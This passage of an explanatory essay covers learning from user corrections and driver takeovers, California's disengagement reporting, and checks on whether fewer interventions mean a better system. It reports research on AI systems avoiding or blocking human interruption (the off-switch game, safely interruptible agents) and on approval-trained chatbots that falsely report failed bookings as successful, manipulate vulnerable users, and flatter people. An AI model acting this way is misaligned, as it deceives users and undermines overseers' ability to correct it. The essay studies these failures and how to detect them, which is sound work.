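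Pooling can also favour the majority completely. Suppose 60% of programmers would accept a coding suggestion only in one style, and the other 40% only in another. Under the simplified Tab reward, the first style is worth 0.35 and the second 0.15. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, it will always suggest the first style, and the 40% will keep rejecting it. Their rejections won't change the model's choice, because the reward already accounts for them. The model could serve both groups better if it could infer the preferred style from the code already in the file.

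A developer could limit this by deciding how widely each correction applies before training on it. Correcting a misread spreadsheet is a reason to change the agent for everyone. A correction that enforces a house style applies only to that company, one that reflects a liking for short sentences applies only to that person, and one that adds a late requirement applies only to the current task. The check used by Don-Yehiya and colleagues is a start, but it only separates feedback that applies to everyone from the rest. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. These would help with house styles, but the developer would still have to decide whose corrections count when two colleagues disagree. Asking the company to put its house style in writing may be better than inferring it from whoever edits most.

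Some preferences also affect people outside the conversation. The simulated student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written shared a model with a simulated teaching assistant and teacher. A real teaching assistant or teacher would probably object to what the student was teaching it, but Wang and colleagues count satisfying the student's preference as a success like any other. Some of the praise in the public chat logs came from users who had persuaded a model to do something harmful. Liu and colleagues leave the question of whose preferences to follow to later work. Corrections alone can't answer it, so a developer has to decide which requests the model shouldn't learn to satisfy, however often people make them.

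### What users agree to

WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free use of a chatbot, an unusually clear exchange. The terms are less clear when corrections are collected inside a commercial product. Neither of Cursor's posts discusses what users were told or whether they could refuse. A programmer who presses Tab to finish a line of code may not know that the keypress also influences how the next version behaves.

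Users could reasonably expect to know whether the developer records only that they made a correction or also its text, whether the correction will change the agent for them alone or for everybody, and whether they can withdraw it later. A general agreement to "improve the product" wouldn't make this clear. Withdrawal is simple when the system keeps corrections as written notes, because it can delete them. Once a correction has helped to change a model's weights, there is no separate entry to delete, which is another reason to store personal tastes as notes.

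Other people's agreement may matter as well as the user's. The finance manager's edited report contains the company's revenue and perhaps the names of clients. The employer may have accepted the software's terms without asking the manager, or the manager may have accepted them without the right to share the figures. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained on one person's use may contain private information and so attract attackers. If several people share that model, one user's information might also appear in an answer to another.

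Stronger privacy protection can make corrections harder to interpret, as when it kept Anthropic from checking Claude's labels. A developer could ask a small group of users for permission to read their corrections in full and ask why they made them, then use the answers to test the automatic labels. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, particularly if those who refuse handle confidential work, so the results may not apply to all users.

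## Checking that fewer takeovers mean a better system

A developer who has trained a system on takeovers will probably count takeovers again to see whether the training worked. Fewer takeovers save supervisors effort, but Gao and colleagues point out that a robot that doesn't get the help it needs may be less safe or fail to finish its task. The count can also fall because people have stopped noticing faults or given up correcting them.

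### What the intervention rate depends on

Take the intervention rate to be the number of takeovers per 100 km, and a fault to be anything in the driving that the driver would want to correct if they noticed it. If drivers take over only because of faults, then

takeovers = faults × chance of noticing a fault × chance of acting on it once noticed

Suppose a car commits 10 faults per 100 km. Its driver notices 80% of them and acts on half of those, which gives 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4 takeovers. The rate could fall to 2 in several ways:

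| | Faults | Chance of noticing | Chance of acting | Takeovers | Faults left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| The car commits half as many faults | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| The driver pays half as much attention | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Taking over becomes more awkward | 10 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 2 | 8 |

Takeovers can fall because the car makes fewer mistakes, because the driver pays less attention, or because the driver finds taking over more awkward. The car has improved only in the first case. In the other two, more mistakes go uncorrected, yet the log contains the same fall in takeovers.

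Drivers also take over when nothing is wrong. If this driver makes one needless takeover per 100 km because they think the car hasn't detected a lorry, the starting rate is 5 per 100 km, and a better display could cut it to 4. That would help the driver without changing how the car drives.

Training on takeovers also changes which faults remain. Suppose five of the ten faults are obvious and five are subtle, and the driver notices all of the obvious ones but only 60% of the subtle ones, which still averages 80%. Most takeovers respond to obvious faults, so training might remove four of those and none of the subtle ones. The takeover rate then halves, from 4 to (1 + 3) × 0.5 = 2, although six of the ten faults remain. The rate still exaggerates the improvement, even though the driver is as attentive as before.

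### Attention to a system that seldom fails

The study of glances around 290 Tesla takeovers found that drivers' glances away from the road lasted longer with Autopilot on than in manual driving. Drivers most often looked down or towards the centre screen, and 22% of those glances lasted more than two seconds. A car at motorway speed travels about 60 metres in two seconds. The study compared automated with manual driving, so it doesn't show whether attention keeps falling over months of use.

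The evidence for a gradual decline is less direct. Zhu and colleagues predict that people will wait longer before correcting a system as they come to trust it, but they did not measure this. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that this may partly be habit. Drivers are probably susceptible to this too.

A drop in the driver's attention can cancel the benefit of a better driving system. Suppose training cuts the system's faults from 10 to 8 per 100 km, while the driver's chance of noticing each one falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If the driver takes over for half of the faults they notice, takeovers fall from 4 to 1.6 per 100 km, but uncorrected faults rise from 6 to 6.4.

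The same problem affects the public's reports about driverless cars. *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a California State Assembly briefing paper for legislators, describes a 2023 letter from San Francisco's transport authority about cars that had stopped and blocked traffic. Emergency calls probably covered only a fraction of these stops. Most of the stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many who did notice wouldn't have thought of calling.

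### California's disengagement reports

California has used takeovers as a public measure the longest. Its 2014 rules required companies testing automated cars to report their "disengagements" every year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined these as occasions when the automation was switched off because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over.

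Campaigners soon used the reports to judge safety. Twenty companies had to file reports for 2017. Automotive Testing Technology International, a trade publication, reported that Waymo's cars had disengaged 63 times, or once every 5,596 miles. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog argued that the reports showed the technology wasn't ready to operate without a human driver. That was reasonable, since test drivers still had to take over, but the figures were a poor basis for ranking companies. A company could lower its rate by testing on quieter roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

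The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected the reports, accepted this limit. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) gave figures for more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 and stated that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports excluded simulations, private roads, other states, and cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needed before it could charge passengers. Nearly half of the test miles were driverless, so nobody was in the driver's seat to notice a fault. A single rate for all 9 million miles would therefore mix two different kinds of event.

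In April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that end the reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. The old definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety, so companies may have disagreed about which takeovers to include. Some commenters on the draft rules had also wanted to avoid the work of reporting routine takeovers.

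Companies must now report other events, along with crashes and miles travelled:

| New measure | What companies report | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably | A poor decision by a system that is working normally |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it | A long stop that ends without anyone driving the car |
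| Hard braking, during testing only | On a road with a limit of at least 35 mph, the car slows by 3 m/s or more, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second | Passing too close, or failing to brake at all |

The hard-braking measure is useful because a computer can record it whether or not a person notices. But a company could lower the figure by making its cars brake too gently in an emergency, so the crash figures remain important. The number of immobilisations also depends on how the term is defined. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. The cars eventually completed their trips, so many of those stops might not count as immobilisations.

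According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), some provisions took effect immediately and others will follow in stages. The new measures should suit regulators better than the old reports did, but they contain almost nothing about whether passengers like how the car drives. Developers who want to know that have to measure it separately.

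### Whether a system gains by letting people stop it

The takeover rate would also fall if the system made it harder for people to step in. A present-day speed control can't disable the brake pedal, but researchers have asked whether a more capable machine would have a reason to do something similar. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can switch itself off, carry out its plan without letting the person stop it, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

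Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 0.7 chance of being worth +1 to the person and a 0.3 chance of being worth −2. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot simply carries out the plan, the expected value is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1

If the robot waits for a person who never makes mistakes, the person allows a good plan and stops a bad one, so the expected value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The robot does better by waiting, even though it expected the plan to be worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the plan might be either good or bad.

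People do make mistakes, though. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. The expected value of waiting becomes

0.7 × (1 − *e*) + 0.3 × *e* × (−2) = 0.7 − 1.3*e*

This is higher than 0.1 only while *e* is below about 0.46. The limit is much stricter for a more confident robot. If the robot thinks there is a 99% chance that the plan is good, carrying it out is worth 0.97 and waiting is worth 0.99 − 1.01*e*, so waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. The robot's confidence may be misplaced, and it would then bypass people when it most needed their correction. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly notes that a robot has less incentive to let an irrational person switch it off if it is too certain of what that person wants.

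Sometimes bypassing a person is the right choice. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also consider adults who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With the S-shaped curve used earlier for takeovers, and *β* set to 1, the person wrongly stops the good plan 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.44, still well above 0.1.

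The value of waiting for the driver also depends on the kind of mistake the driver makes. If the driver is looking at a phone and never stops anything, waiting is worth 0.1, the same as carrying on without them. If a nervous driver stops every plan, waiting is worth 0. In this model, needless takeovers therefore give a robot more reason to bypass its driver than inattention does. This gives developers another reason to reduce needless takeovers by showing drivers what the car has detected.

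The result also depends on the robot treating a stop as information about what the person wants. If people pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 0.1. Many training methods don't teach the robot to treat takeovers this way. RLIF, for example, penalizes each takeover with a reward of −1, so a robot that could block takeovers would have a reason to, whatever it believed about the person's judgement.

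### Keeping interruptions out of what a system learns

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) instead want a robot to learn the same behaviour whether or not people interrupt it, so that it doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time the trip takes. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner considers carrying boxes more important.

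Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Q-learning estimates the value of an action from its reward and the *best* action available next:

reward + *γ* × value of the best next action

Sarsa, another standard method, uses the action the robot *actually* takes next:

reward + *γ* × value of the next action taken

Suppose *γ*, the discount on later rewards, is 0.9, and the robot has just gone outside. Carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Q-learning assigns the trip a value of 0.9 even if someone then forces the robot to shut down, because carrying a box was the best action available. Sarsa averages the two outcomes and assigns the trip a value of 0.45, which is less than the value of sorting boxes. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses the action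 the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

The proofs require the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, so interruptions can't be completely certain from the start. The proofs also leave open whether the result extends to methods that adjust a policy directly, which developers often use to train language models. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that deleting the interrupted attempts can itself introduce bias. For example, if a developer deletes every approach to a lorry that ended in a takeover, the remaining records make the car's approaches look better than they were.

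More importantly for learning from takeovers, the approach assumes that the reward function is already correct. If rain damages the robot but the reward function doesn't account for it, a safely interruptible robot will keep going out in the rain, and people will have to keep rescuing it. Its takeover rate will never improve, even though it has learned exactly what its developer intended. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot takes each stop as evidence that its plan was bad.

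A developer can use both approaches, but not for the same takeover. The car should learn nothing when a driver takes over because they want to drive a mountain road themselves, but it should learn from a takeover made because the gap was too narrow. The developer therefore needs to know why the driver took over before choosing an approach. Adding a penalty for every takeover to the reward function removes the protection, because even Q-learning will then learn to avoid interruptions.

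### Winning approval without doing better work

A system can reduce complaints by hiding its failures, even if it has no control over an off switch. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Just as many bookings failed, but users had almost no chance of noticing.

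In another test, users talked to a chatbot as if to a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues found no difference between this model and the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

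The obvious remedies worked only partly. The researchers had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking test, this stopped the false claims, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Adding ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, had little effect on the harmful advice. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, which could have given a developer false confidence.

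These experiments show what training on approval can produce, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. The models were also small by today's standards.

Later evidence from real products is less dramatic but more relevant. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its automated tests had looked good, and users who tried the update early had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model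 felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in commercial use, explains why ratings can reward the wrong things. Users often left an early clarifying question unrated and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so a model that predicted ratings favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange compliments. The team didn't train directly on the predictions and used them only as one of several scores for ranking answers. Cursor's Composer had the opposite problem, learning to ask too many questions. A developer therefore can't assume that user reactions always push a model in the same direction.

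*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a more general explanation, proving that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with a user's false belief, but 40% of its highest-scoring answers do. Training towards high scores will then make agreement more common. A developer could check both percentages on a sample of answers before training.

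Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulated test. This argument is stronger for code that fails as soon as someone runs it than for mistakes that users discover much later, such as a missing booking. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, instead of a single reaction, to help developers spot this kind of cheating. A chatbot that earned more thumbs-up while users increasingly abandoned their tasks would then look suspicious.

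### How to judge a project

Suppose takeovers have fallen from 4 to 2 per 100 km since a developer started training on them. The following checks can help show whether the car has improved.

**The developer can ask a sample of people why they intervened.** It should choose takeovers at random and ask the same questions before and after the update. With 400 answers, the share giving any particular reason has a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points. The answers can show whether takeovers fell because drivers had fewer complaints about the driving or for another reason, such as better navigation. They can't reveal faults that nobody noticed, and their quality depends on drivers' memory and on their patience, which can run out quickly, as happened with Tesla's compulsory menu.

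**The developer should measure safety and satisfaction separately from takeovers.** Crashes are the most important safety measure, but they are too rare to measure quickly. If a car travels 100,000 km without a crash, the developer can be 95% confident only that it crashes less than about once every 33,000 km, roughly two or three years of ordinary driving. Close passes and hard braking provide more data, although they don't always lead to crashes. To measure satisfaction, the developer should ask all drivers to rate the car, including those who never take over, much as the Porsche researchers did in their simulator. Ratings can show whether people like the car but not whether it is safe, as OpenAI's experience suggests, so the developer shouldn't approve an update that does badly on safety just because its ratings are good.

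To test whether drivers notice faults, the developer can make the car commit harmless ones, such as drifting within its lane, in a simulator or on a closed track, and then ask drivers what they noticed. If drivers noticed 40 out of 50 faults before the update and 20 out of 50 afterwards, the chance of noticing has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4. If they still act on half of what they notice, 2 takeovers per 100 km imply 2 / (0.4 × 0.5) = 10 faults, the same as before the update, so the car hasn't improved. But people who know they are in a test are probably more watchful than usual. A camera in the car can show where drivers look on ordinary trips, but not what they notice. With software agents, the developer could insert known errors into drafts, provided users have agreed to this and the developer removes the errors before anyone relies on the work.

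To measure how much an update trained on takeovers reduces them, the developer should randomly assign drivers to the updated car or the old version and follow both groups over the same months. If takeovers fall from 4 to 2 with the update and from 4 to 3 without it, the update accounts for only half of the drop. The rest may come from drivers getting used to the car or from better weather. The comparison can't show why the update reduced takeovers. The update might have removed faults, or its smoother driving might have made drivers less attentive, so the developer should also test drivers' attention in both groups.

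**Look for faults nobody corrected.** Reviewers can watch recordings of the same trips and mark faults without knowing where the driver took over. Each clip should therefore end before any takeover. The overlap between the reviewers' list and the driver's takeovers gives an estimate of the total. The table uses 1,000 km of driving and leaves out takeovers that had nothing to do with a fault:

| | Before the update | After the update |
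|---|---|---|
| Faults the driver corrected | 40 | 20 |
| Faults the reviewers found | 50 | 50 |
| Faults on both lists | 20 | 10 |
| Share of the reviewers' faults that the driver corrected | 40% | 20% |
| Estimated total faults | 40 / 0.4 = 100 | 20 / 0.2 = 100 |

This estimate assumes that reviewers are no more likely to find a fault the driver corrected than any other fault. But drivers and reviewers will both tend to notice obvious faults and miss subtle ones, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. Reviewers also can't judge how much room a particular driver likes, so the developer should ask drivers to review some of their own uneventful trips.

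For software agents, the developer can compare what the agent told the user with the record of what it did. That would have exposed the false bookings immediately. But a random sample can miss behaviour aimed at a few people. If an agent manipulates 2% of its users, a sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them, and the developer would need about 150 to reduce that chance to 5%. Williams and colleagues recommend closely inspecting suspicious outputs from the conversations used in training, because general tests may never include the cues that trigger the behaviour. The reviewer must still recognise the manipulation, which is harder when the agent only asks whether someone really wants to travel in bad weather.
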